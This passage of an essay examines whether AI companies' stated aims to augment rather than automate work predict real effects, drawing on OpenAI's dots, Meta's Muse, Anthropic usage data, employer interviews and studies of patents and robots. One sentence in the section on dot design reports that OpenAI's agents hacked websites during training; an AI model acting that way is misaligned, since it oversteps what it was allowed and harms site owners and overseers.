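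OpenAI's agents, called dots, followed on 29 September. People send a dot work through text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it uses whatever apps they have connected. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that a dot contacts the user only when something needs review or attention. In OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the heading "Dots can work on their own" appears above "Dots are an extension of you" and "You're always in control". OpenAI seems willing to advertise the same product both as a substitute for the user's effort and as a way to extend what the user can do.

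*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how the journalist Casey Newton gave a dot some of his office work, all of which a human assistant might have done. The dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped complete an insurance document by finding his lease and looking through city websites and budget files.

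When Zuckerberg published his letter, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasted the home assistant it described, which would watch him exercise and help his daughter bake, with other companies' agents for automating work. The difference has since narrowed. Muse can help a user set up a business, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using a dot to look for a flat or claim a refund when a television drops in price.

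The main remaining differences are who pays and for what. Muse is free, and Meta plans to take a share of the transactions it handles. Dots originally required a plan costing at least $100 a month, but OpenAI added them to its $20 plan on 2 December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

*OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's business products, said people could already use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to do much of what dots do, but with more effort. OpenAI had mostly changed how it presented the technology. If the same system can be a programmer's tool in spring and a personal assistant in autumn, its developer's intent for one of those products isn't much of a guide to what the system will end up doing.

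None of this shows that Zuckerberg is insincere about empowering individuals. "Personal" describes who directs the AI and "augmenting" describes which tasks people keep, so a company can deliver one without the other. A freelance designer who uses an agent to do the invoices has automated a task and keeps the benefit, but when a design firm replaces its invoicing clerk with an agent, the benefit goes to the firm. OpenAI sells to both individuals and firms, and offers organisations their own "specialist" dots.

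In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue that the distinction matters less now that agents can carry out whole workflows under human supervision. They want managers to ask instead how to use agents to create growth. That is sensible advice for managers, but workers still need to know how many supervisors there will be. If one person with agents can do the work of ten, that person's job has been augmented, but the other nine will need other work unless demand rises tenfold.

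### Why statements are weak evidence

A company can say that it wants to help workers whether or not it does. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers sincerely want to augment work. All 50 say so, and so do 40 of the others, because it sounds good. A developer that says it wants to augment work then has about a 56% chance of being sincere, compared with 50% for a developer picked at random from all 100.

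AI developers have several reasons to promise that their products will augment work rather than automate it. Smith wrote in March 2026 that the industry's pitch amounted to putting people on welfare forever and perhaps wiping out the species, and polls show that the American public has turned strongly against AI. Some politicians have discussed nationalising the leading companies. Smith also thinks OpenAI may want to look like the human-friendly alternative to Anthropic, which had overtaken it in revenue. Many corporate customers and investors, however, like the idea of a smaller wage bill.

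Altman's remarks have varied a lot. By Smith's account, he warned of "a new idle class" in 2014, and wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. In July 2025, according to Cohen, he said that AI would make customer support jobs disappear. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he predicted that by late 2028 data centres could hold more cognitive capacity than exists outside them, and that presidents and chief executives would eventually be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. The post about elevating people came less than two months later.

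Some of this variation is innocent. Smith points out that Altman has said for years that people would find new things to do, so the 2026 message is partly a change of emphasis. Altman has also revised his forecast of job losses. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, reports that he told a bank's conference in Sydney he had expected AI to eliminate more white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Updating a forecast is good, but it makes his statements harder to use as evidence of a stable aim, especially since Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' empowerment for a more resilient society.

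People within a company can also have different priorities. Dawn Song, Meta's new head of AI research, said in June 2026 that the goal was not to replace humans. In the same announcement, covered in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026), she called for agents that are "economically valuable", wording close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. A manifesto can also omit how the company makes its money. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's 6,542-word letter and none of "advertising", although Meta had just earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a quarter.

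Smith gives the best argument for paying attention anyway. He thinks people who keep repeating that AI will augment workers may come to believe it, or at least start to wonder how to make it true, and that their research might then change direction. This is plausible, since researchers choose projects partly by what they think AI is for. But the change would take years to show up in products, and nobody could be sure the slogan had caused it.

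### What would be better evidence

An action that an insincere company would find expensive would be better evidence of intent. Suppose the same 100 developers are each offered a profitable contract to replace a call centre's staff, and 30 sincere developers refuse it but only 5 insincere ones do. A developer that refuses then has a 30 in 35 chance, or 86%, of being sincere.

Pricing is useful evidence of what a developer gains from. A developer that charges an employer $30 a month per worker receives $3,000 a month for 100 workers, but only $1,800 if its product lets the employer dismiss 40 of them. A developer that charges for each finished piece of work loses nothing when the workers leave, and may earn more. Meta's planned cut of transactions would reward it for getting errands finished. OpenAI's subscriptions are harder to interpret because it charges per person, but asks up to $500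 a month from people who want to delegate the most work.

Design constraints can also be good evidence of an intent to augment work, but only if they protect the worker's role. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that when a dot does research nobody has requested, it can read information but not change anything. A dot also asks before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software. These precautions are sensible, particularly as OpenAI's agents have hacked websites during training. But an employer who had dismissed an entire department would want them just as much, to stop an agent from deleting the company's accounts. A constraint that required a trained nurse to make the diagnosis would be much stronger evidence of an intent to augment nurses.

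Contracts used to provide some evidence about OpenAI. Its agreement with Microsoft contained a clause about AGI, so the term "AGI" affected what the two companies owed each other. Smith notes that they have removed the clause. OpenAI can now talk about AGI as much or as little as it likes without affecting that deal.

A company's spending is evidence of whether it intends to automate or augment work only if the money couldn't serve the opposite aim. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) puts Meta's planned capital spending for the year at up to $145 billion. That shows that Zuckerberg is serious about AI, but the same data centres could run AI that tutors children or AI that replaces clerks. It would be more useful to know how much of its research budget a company spends on helping people and AI do better together than either does alone.

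A company could report how much a person adds to what its AI can do alone. Suppose a lawyer scores 60 on a drafting test, an AI system scores 80, and the lawyer working with the AI scores 82. The AI raises the lawyer's score by 22 points, a large gain from augmentation, but the lawyer adds only two points to the AI's score, and a client might not pay a lawyer's fee for them. If developers advertised both figures, buyers could see whether a product makes people more useful or only helps them match the AI's performance.

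### Designing AI to work with people

Unger and Narayanan describe what a developer would have to build to put collaboration first. They argue that this involves technical problems the industry mostly ignores, so a company can't turn an autonomous agent into a good collaborator just by giving it a friendlier interface.

One of these problems is that people can't tell how most AI systems reach their results. Developers usually judge a model on its final output. The steps that lead to it may be hidden, or so unlike the way people work that seeing them doesn't help. Unger and Narayanan want "white-box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties, drafts and other intermediate work. An accountant could then correct a wrong assumption about depreciation before the agent built a tax return on it.

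White-box agents need different training data. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings might produce a convincing new one, but if it has never seen a sketch or a revision, it can't take a painter through the steps of making one. Unger and Narayanan call records of those steps "process traces." Programmers have left huge numbers of them in public code repositories, where anyone can see how a program changed over time. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable.

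To show why this matters, Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI developers had to train coding agents to produce binaries directly. A binary is a file of machine instructions that people mostly can't read, and a computer normally creates it by translating the readable source code that programmers write. In the imagined world, a programmer who asked for a change would get back another unreadable file. Unger and Narayanan think programmers would find this dystopian, and that such agents would replace programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. They suggest that most other professions are now heading for an equivalent situation.

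The example is persuasive about what programmers would lose, but it also exposes a weakness in the proposal. Readable steps let a person take part in the work, but they don't give an employer a reason to pay that person. Real coding agents write readable code, and coding is also where agents have become especially good at working alone. The public repositories helped with both.

Unger and Narayanan recognise that process traces can help either automate or augment work. They describe a quiet gold rush for these traces, involving specialist data companies such as Mercor as well as Meta, which records its employees' keystrokes to train its models. They think Meta is doing this to replace those employees. Workers have reason to be suspicious. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports that King, which makes Candy Crush, dismissed developers who had just finished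 building AI tools to generate the game's levels faster.

Another requirement is speed. Unger and Narayanan compare a slow model to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question. Suppose a person needs two minutes to read each answer and reply. If the model takes 20 minutes to answer, they can have about 11 exchanges in four hours and are busy 9% of the time. If it takes 30 seconds, they can have 96 exchanges and are busy 80% of the time. The slow model almost forces its user to hand over a whole task and do something else. A developer who makes a model think longer to score better may therefore push people towards delegation without planning to.

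Wang and Lu (2025), in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, a paper from Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, propose a way for people and agents to share control of a long project. Software would represent the structure of the work explicitly, so that people could inspect it and the plan could change as the work went on. In a legal case, for instance, a lawyer could see that the agent was going to draft the argument before checking the precedents, and reverse the order. OpenAI's shared workspace, where people and agents can edit the same slides at once, is a step towards this, although a document is much easier to share than a plan.

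People who oversee AI agents also need to stay good enough at the work to evaluate what they see. A radiologist who has not read a scan unaided for three years, for example, would struggle to check a list of 500 intermediate steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make oversight harder and that long-term reliance on them weakens the skills that oversight requires. They want developers to build in support for critical judgement and employers to adopt practices that maintain workers' skills.

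Of these features, support for human skills is probably the best evidence of a developer's intent. A company that planned to remove the person would still have reason to want process traces, fast models and readable steps, because they help it train and debug its agents, but it would have little reason to pay to maintain that person's skills.

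## How people and firms use the AI they are given

A company that builds an AI to assist people can't ensure that customers use it that way. One accountant might ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule and then prepare the return herself, while another might paste in the client's records and file whatever it produces. The second link, from product to use, holds only if most customers use a product as its developer intended.

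AI companies can check how people use their products more directly than the makers of lathes or cash machines could, because every request passes through their computers. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures in a series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index. Its researchers have Claude answer set questions about samples of anonymised conversations, such as what the user wanted done and how much of the work the user handed over.

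### How the Economic Index sorts conversations

Anthropic puts each conversation into one of five patterns. It counts two of them as automation and three as augmentation.

| Pattern | What the user does | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task and takes the result | Translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then sends back corrections or errors | Editing an email, then making it more casual | Automation |
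| Task iteration | Works on something with Claude over several rounds | Redrafting a report together | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | How a tax rule works | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Looking for gaps in a finished contract | Augmentation |

The automation share is the fraction of conversations that fall into the directive and feedback-loop patterns. Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. Anthropic's June 2026 report gives the email example as a feedback loop, but another reader could reasonably call it iteration, since the user looked at a draft and asked for a better one. The distinction matters because the totals for automation and augmentation are usually close. In November 2025, 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, counted as augmentation and 45% as automation. If Claude had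 classified five more conversations in every hundred as automation instead of augmentation, automation would have led by 50% to 47%.

### Chat windows and business software

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) compared three samples from Claude.ai. The August figures in this table are calculated from the changes it reported between August and November.

| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
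|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive pattern alone | 27% | 39% | 32% |

Anthropic suggests that automation rose until August because its models had improved and users had become more familiar with them. Automation then fell over the next three months, during which Anthropic added file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude handles a workflow. Anthropic thinks these features may have encouraged people to stay involved. If so, product design shapes use, but several features arrived at once and the mix of users may have changed too. The direction of the change would also have been hard to predict, because an assistant that remembers the user's preferences and can produce a finished file seems just as suitable for delegating work as for working alongside the user.

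Anthropic still believes the underlying trend is towards automation because automation's share was higher in November than in January, but three samples are weak evidence for a trend. PPC Land reports that augmentation rose slightly again, to 53%, in February 2026.

The chat figures can also stay level while people automate more of their work elsewhere. In *Learning curves*, the report on that February sample, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was continuing to move from Claude.ai, where people tended to work alongside the model, to more automated workflows in business software. Suppose 52 of 100 Claude.ai conversations are augmented, and then ten augmented and ten automated coding conversations move to software that automates all of them. The published share of augmented conversations on Claude.ai barely changes, from 52% to 52.5% (42 of 80), but the share across both products falls to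 42%.

A large part of Claude.ai's traffic is unrelated to anyone's job. Anthropic classified around 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets one has probably added a directive conversation to the automation share without displacing a worker.

Businesses can also use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation in 77% of business uses of the API, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. By November, office and administrative tasks had grown to 13% of API records, which Anthropic took as a sign that firms were automating back-office work such as processing documents and managing email.

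The gap between 77% for the API and 50% for chat is probably the clearest evidence that a product and its use go together, though customers still have a lot of freedom in how they use each product. With equal numbers of API and chat conversations, those percentages give a correlation of about 0.28 between the product and the pattern of use. If the other three links in the four-link chain each have a correlation of 0.9, which is generous, the correlation between intent and power is about 0.20. Errors in Claude's sorting would make the true correlation between product and use higher than 0.28. But a company that has already decided to automate its invoices will choose the API, so some of the correlation reflects the customer's plans rather than the product's effect.

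The 77% figure cannot be reliably updated. PPC Land reports that the automation share of API traffic fell sharply by February 2026, but attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, so firms may not have changed their behaviour.

### The same task in Claude Code and in chat

Anthropic's June 2026 report has a better comparison, of Claude Code with chat and Cowork combined. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which can read, write and run programs for long periods without help. Anthropic had Claude rate how much each conversation left to the AI's judgement, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

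Claude's average autonomy rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. Anthropic then sorted the conversations by what they produced, such as a script, a translation or a blog post. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and snippets of code.

About two thirds of the overall gap, or roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. The rest came from people using Claude Code for different tasks. Blog posts are a good example of the greater delegation, because writing one doesn't require a coding agent. In the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or an article, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times, while in the median Claude Code session that did so, the user typed a single prompt.

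Claude Code users also tend to use a stronger model, which they might trust to do more. Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic repeated the comparison using only conversations with Sonnet, another of its models. The gap shrank to 0.26 points but didn't disappear, and Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

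That conclusion is reasonable for the products compared. A gap of 0.37 is about 9% of the scale's range, so the two products are not far apart. The gap might have been larger if Anthropic had compared Claude Code with chat alone, because Cowork is also an agent that can work for hours.

It is much less clear that the design of Claude Code causes people to delegate. A gap between the products could appear without any effect of design if some people like to delegate and always give the AI a 4, while everyone else always gives it a 3, whichever product they open. If the delegators account for 60% of Claude Code sessions and 23% of chat conversations, the averages will be 3.60 and 3.23, a gap of 0.37. Comparing blog posts with blog posts, or Sonnet with Sonnet, doesn't rule this out, because a person who wants a post written without further discussion may open Claude Code for that reason.

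There is some evidence that people differ in how much they use AI to automate work. Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to a survey and found that women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after accounting for occupation. People who thought AI could do more of their work also had higher automation shares, although this belief could be either a cause or a result of how they used AI.

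Design surely still has some effect. A chat window returns an answer and waits for a reply, while an agent that can open files and test its own work gives the user fewer reasons to interrupt. Anthropic could estimate this effect more accurately by comparing the same person's sessions in the chat product and in Claude Code, and more accurately still by giving randomly chosen users a version of Claude Code that stops more often to ask. Without such evidence, one can say only that design and the user's plans both contribute, in unknown proportions.

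Even a large effect of design wouldn't settle the larger question about intent. The same company makes both products under the same mission statement, so its general aims can't explain why people delegate more in one than in the other. The relevant decision here is the narrower one about what a particular product can do alone.

People also use a product differently as its models improve, even when its purpose stays the same. Anthropic (2025) studied its own engineers and researchers in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* and found that Claude Code completed around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

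Counting conversations may also understate how much work people give to agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If 95 people each have a ten-minute chat and five people each give an agent an eight-hour job, the agents account for 5% of the sessions but 72% of the time.

### The colleague who wasn't hired

The main weakness of all these figures is that the form of a conversation doesn't show whether an employer needed fewer people afterwards. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts after its executives started using AI to write their own SQL database queries. An executive who works through a few versions of a query with Claude is iterating, which the Economic Index would count as augmentation. The executive can indeed do something new, but the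 data wouldn't show that the company no longer needs a junior analyst.

Assuming that automation reduces employment can also be a mistake. A nurse who has Claude write up her notes has automated a task, but if the hospital is short of nurses, it will use the extra hour and employ just as many.

Anthropic offers one argument that the most valuable uses of Claude augment work. It compared conversations about tasks from the top third of occupations by wage with those about tasks from the bottom third. In the higher-paid group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. More work by Claude therefore didn't mean less involvement by the user, which Anthropic says looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. But the extra turns only show that the people using Claude were involved, not whether their firm had cut jobs. They would look the same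 at a firm that had always had ten such users and at one that had gone from twenty to ten.

The effect of automation also depends on which tasks people hand over. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic worked out what would be left of various jobs if workers stopped doing the tasks that Claude already does for its users. Travel agents would lose complicated planning and keep the routine work of buying tickets and collecting payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. The same share of automation could therefore make a property manager's remaining work more skilled and a travel agent's less skilled.

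Surveying users doesn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's survey, people who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about their pay, their job security and four other aspects of work. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more, although the pattern hardly changed after it adjusted for how long people had used Claude. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, while more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%.

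Both beliefs could be right. The respondents were regular Claude users, 23% of them managers, and many probably benefit from delegating work that a junior colleague might have done. Another 27% said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. If someone learns enough from Claude to avoid paying a solicitor, the conversation counts as augmentation even though the solicitor loses a client.

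### What 58 companies did with Claude

For *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, Anthropic economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory asked employers about hiring in 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and a trucking business. The interviews were anonymous, and the economists chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026).

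Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two, about 3%, described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. A researcher who counted only dismissals would therefore have missed most of the effect. According to Neely, most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from leaving jobs unfilled when people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it had an agent check documents against its rules.

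Other losses fell outside the companies. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that nine of the 58 had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal adds that offshore contractors were especially affected. An AI assistant that helps an American employee may therefore replace a programmer in another country.

These answers depend on guesses about what would have happened without AI. One start-up said it would have needed four times as many employees, but it might never have got that far if it had had to pay them. Managers may also prefer to credit a hiring freeze to AI when the real reason is weak sales. The two-thirds figure counts companies, not jobs, so it can't show how many people went unhired. Still, these answers bear much more directly on who is needed than any count of directive conversations does.

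The interviews also suggest that a developer's design does not settle how firms use a product. All 58 companies had access to Claude, yet some made opposite decisions about beginners. One company did without junior analysts. At a law firm where Claude could draft some documents, junior and senior lawyers began reviewing the drafts together so that the juniors would still develop their judgement. In both companies, management decided whether to keep training people.

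Individual users often had little say over how their work was organised. A director of operations in hotel services told the interviewers that "the individual doesn't have the authority to change the work", according to AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026). The most valuable of the nearly 300 uses in the study tended to involve reorganising jobs, which only an employer can do. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole workflow. Others moved people to work that AI couldn't handle, such as sales decisions and reviewing code.

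Managers couldn't dictate AI use either. One law firm centrally built automations that its staff hardly used. Employee resistance came up as an obstacle 43 times, and having too much AI output to review came up 49 times.

Some uses both augmented and automated work. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used Claude to build software that monitors filtration. Claude clearly extended what the inspector could do, but he and others like him were mostly building software to take over tasks. Of the about 100 pieces of software built with AI that the economists could categorise, 80% automated something that a person used to do by hand.

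One reason employers currently keep people on is that AI's work needs checking. AI Founders argues that better models will only add to the work waiting for review, because they produce more. That would be true if every piece of output needed the same amount of checking. But if a new model produces twice as much and people need to check only a quarter of it, instead of all of it, the amount of reviewing falls by half. Companies hire reviewers because models make mistakes, and developers are working hard to remove those mistakes.

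Staff at these companies knew that the time AI saved them was worth protecting. Huxiu describes an executive who found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI was saving them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. At another company, supervisors used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask staff why they had slowed down. Huxiu reports that among the uses with an identifiable benefit, 55% raised the company's output and only 7% directly benefited employees. Extra rest accounted for 1%. The firm is the first to benefit from higher output, though it could lead to higher pay later.

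### Anthropic's own workforce

Anthropic is a useful case because it is both the developer and the customer, so it is in the best position to ensure that its product is used as the developer intends. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, counting only interactive sessions. Output per person had risen, with more code produced per employee, more sales closed per salesperson and more contracts processed.

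Anthropic was also hiring a smaller proportion of beginners. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that junior employees fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. Because Anthropic has been growing quickly, the number of junior employees may still have risen. If its technical staff had doubled over that period, the number would have risen by a third. But advertised openings for junior technical roles had also dropped steeply since December, so the company does seem to have become less interested in hiring beginners.

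The people who stayed began doing different work. The share of interactive sessions with Claude spent on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%. In the spring, AI took over writing short pieces of text for the company's website, and the team that had done this moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. This closely resembles the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which new tasks replace automated ones. Such moves were easier for Anthropic than they would be for most employers, because the company was expanding and had made a point of finding new positions for people whose jobs were at risk.

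Human attention had become scarce. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. In the task model, people benefit from being the bottleneck, as the bakery's owner benefited from having the only ovens. That probably helps experienced staff at Anthropic, whose judgement managers now value more, but it doesn't help applicants who haven't had a chance to develop that judgement.

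Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study. The Guardian noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November, and a company that hopes to sell shares has a reason to tell investors that its product does six times as many hours of work as its staff. Bot Mutiny also notes that the study recommends giving workers stock, because Anthropic's economists find it hard to imagine pro-worker AI adoption in which workers own no stake. This implies that they don't expect good product design alone to make adoption pro-worker.

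### What OpenAI's users do

Another developer's figures can help show whether these patterns are specific to Claude. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues studied about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. They used automated classifiers to sort messages into "asking" for information or advice (49%), "doing", which means getting ChatGPT to produce something (40%), and "expressing", which has no clear purpose (11%).

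Doing made up a larger share of work-related messages, about 56%. Most of those involved writing, and in about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text they supplied. So people handed over more for work, but often only part of the job.

The two companies' figures show different trends. Asking grew faster than doing on ChatGPT in the year to mid-2025, while Claude.ai's users were moving towards automation for much of the same period. Both could be accurate, because a larger proportion of Claude's users were programmers, and delegation was becoming easiest in coding. But the difference means that neither company's users are a safe guide to how other companies' users behave.

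ChatGPT's 40% for "doing" and Claude.ai's 45% for automation measure different things, because OpenAI's researchers classified messages and Anthropic classifies conversations. A request for a cover letter followed by four requests for changes could count as five "doing" messages on ChatGPT but one augmented conversation on Claude. The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, where an employer's decision to replace staff would be most likely to appear.

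OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) covers businesses and is partly based on a survey of about 9,000 workers. Three quarters of users said that AI let them complete tasks they previously couldn't. That fits the definition of augmentation, but as with the executives' SQL queries, somebody else may have been paid to do those tasks before.

Both companies are studying their own products, and they choose what to measure and when to publish. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic benefits from making its technology look revolutionary. But a developer worried about regulation would rather make it look harmless. Anthropic has published findings that fit both interests. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, McCrory wrote that AI was having no significant impact on the US labour market. Four months later, he and his colleagues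 published the interviews in which most companies said they were hiring less.

The lack of comparable figures from different developers is a more serious problem for forecasting from intent. A researcher would need to compare developers with different aims to find out whether those aims affect how people use their products, and Anthropic's records only allow comparisons between Anthropic products. OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse would make a good test because they are similar agents from companies with different stated aims. An outside researcher could put a sample of sessions from each through the same classifier, then ask the users' employers whom they had hired since.

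## What happened to jobs and pay after automating and augmenting technologies

Anthropic's records show what people ask Claude to do, and its interviews include accounts of some employers hiring less. Neither source covers enough jobs to test the third link, which is how people's use of a technology affects employers' need for workers. Economists have tested this link by comparing hundreds of occupations or local areas over years or decades.

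### Eighty years of patents

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, ran the longest of these tests, using US data from 1940 to 2018. (David Autor also co-wrote the paper on pro-worker AI.) To decide which inventions automate an occupation and which augment it, they compared the text of US utility patents issued since 1920 with a government dictionary of the tasks in each occupation. They also compared the patents with the Census Bureau's index of roughly 30,000 job titles, which gives an idea of what each occupation produces. They converted each text into numbers representing the meaning of its words, so a patent could match a job without using the same vocabulary. They kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that other inventors often cited.

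A patent counts as automation if it resembles a description of an occupation's tasks, because the invention may do what the worker did. It counts as augmentation if it resembles the occupation's job titles, because the invention may improve or extend what the occupation offers. It can also count as both or neither. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor counts as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for repairing fingernails counts as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians.

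Employment grew faster in occupations with more augmentation patents and more slowly in those with more automation patents. This might only mean that growing occupations attract inventors, so Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents to predict where patents would appear two decades later, and measured the effect of the predicted part. They estimated that 10% more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more exposure to automation lowered it by 0.42%. Doubling exposure would therefore raise employment by about 2.5% for augmentation and lower it by about 2.9% for automation. Augmentation also raised pay per worker slightly, once they allowed for changes in who did the work.

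These results support the third link, but the same occupations tend to be exposed to both automation and augmentation patents. If both kinds doubled, their effects would almost cancel, leaving employment about 0.4% lower after a decade. The balance also seems to have worsened for workers. Doubling both would have raised employment by about 1.7% a decade on the estimates for 1940 to 1980, but lowered it by about 1.6% on those for 1980 to 2018. But the earlier estimate for automation is very imprecise, and Autor and colleagues warn that their measure of exposure is too rough to support definite conclusions about the change.

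Factors other than invention also affected how quickly new kinds of work appeared. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected, while the changing age of the population sped it up in others, such as nursing and waiting tables. Few augmentation patents concerned those personal service jobs.

The study classifies inventions by what they do rather than by what their inventors intended. One of its automation patents is for a wash-and-wear coat, which the computer matched to laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The inventor probably wanted to make a convenient coat and may never have thought about launderers. The method can also label a tool as automation when it would ordinarily be called augmentation. A patent for an electric cable stripper would describe stripping cable, one of an electrician's tasks, so it could easily count as automation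 even though the electrician still does the work. The results are therefore better evidence about inventions that expand what an occupation offers than about assistants that help people do their existing tasks faster.

### Industrial robots in three countries

Industrial robots are a clearer case of automation, because the International Federation of Robotics counts only machines that are reprogrammable, can do several jobs such as welding and painting, and don't need a human operator. If automation always reduced employment, robots should reduce it almost everywhere.

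*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In a community of 100,000 adults with 60,000 in work, adding 60 robots would mean 200 fewer people employed.

Nobody had counted the robots in each town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If car makers nationwide add 20 robots per thousand workers, a town where 30% of workers make cars has an exposure of 6 from that industry, and a town where 3% do has 0.6. American firms might have bought robots because their industries were already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in the same industries in other rich countries. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) found no offsetting job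 gains in any group of occupations or at any level of education. They also found no similar harm from other computer equipment or from capital in general, so the result doesn't apply to every machine that makes a firm more productive.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method in Germany, which had far more robots per worker, and found no effect on total employment. Manufacturing lost jobs, though about half as many as in the United States, and new jobs in services made up for them. Existing factory workers tended to stay with the same employer and move to new tasks, often for better pay. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who started their careers in services instead. Workers who had to leave their plant or industry lost a lot of income.

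The German losses were concentrated where unions were weaker. Boustan and colleagues found a similar pattern when computerised machine tools spread through American factories. Strong unions may therefore limit job losses from automation, at least for the people they represent.

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) found that one more robot per thousand workers in Japan raised local employment by 2.2%, whereas the equivalent American estimate was a fall of 1.6%. The study used 40 years of robot prices. Welding robots became much cheaper while assembly robots did not, so vehicle makers, who do a lot of welding, benefited more than electronics firms. When an industry's robots became 1% cheaper, it employed 0.44% more people, because lower costs let it sell more.

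The contrast may come partly from what Adachi and colleagues measured. When welding robots get cheaper, welding costs less at factories that already use them, which is closer to improving an existing machine than to automating another task. Results within Japan also differ. *Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* reports that robots led manufacturing firms to create some jobs and destroy a larger number.

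The Japanese result is compatible with the patent study because the patent study compared occupations within the same industry. A car industry with cheap robots could employ fewer welders but more people overall. Automation therefore predicts fairly well which workers employers will need less, but not total employment in an industry or a country. The loss to particular workers may matter more for power, since demand for car salespeople doesn't help a welder negotiate a raise.

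### What AI patents target

*AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) uses similar methods on AI patents and reports that automation dominates, because the vast majority of the patents concern tasks where AI could replace workers. Patents that build on existing technology mostly involve predictable tasks that people do alone. More disruptive patents tend to involve unpredictable mental tasks, also done alone. The same emphasis on automation appears in healthcare.

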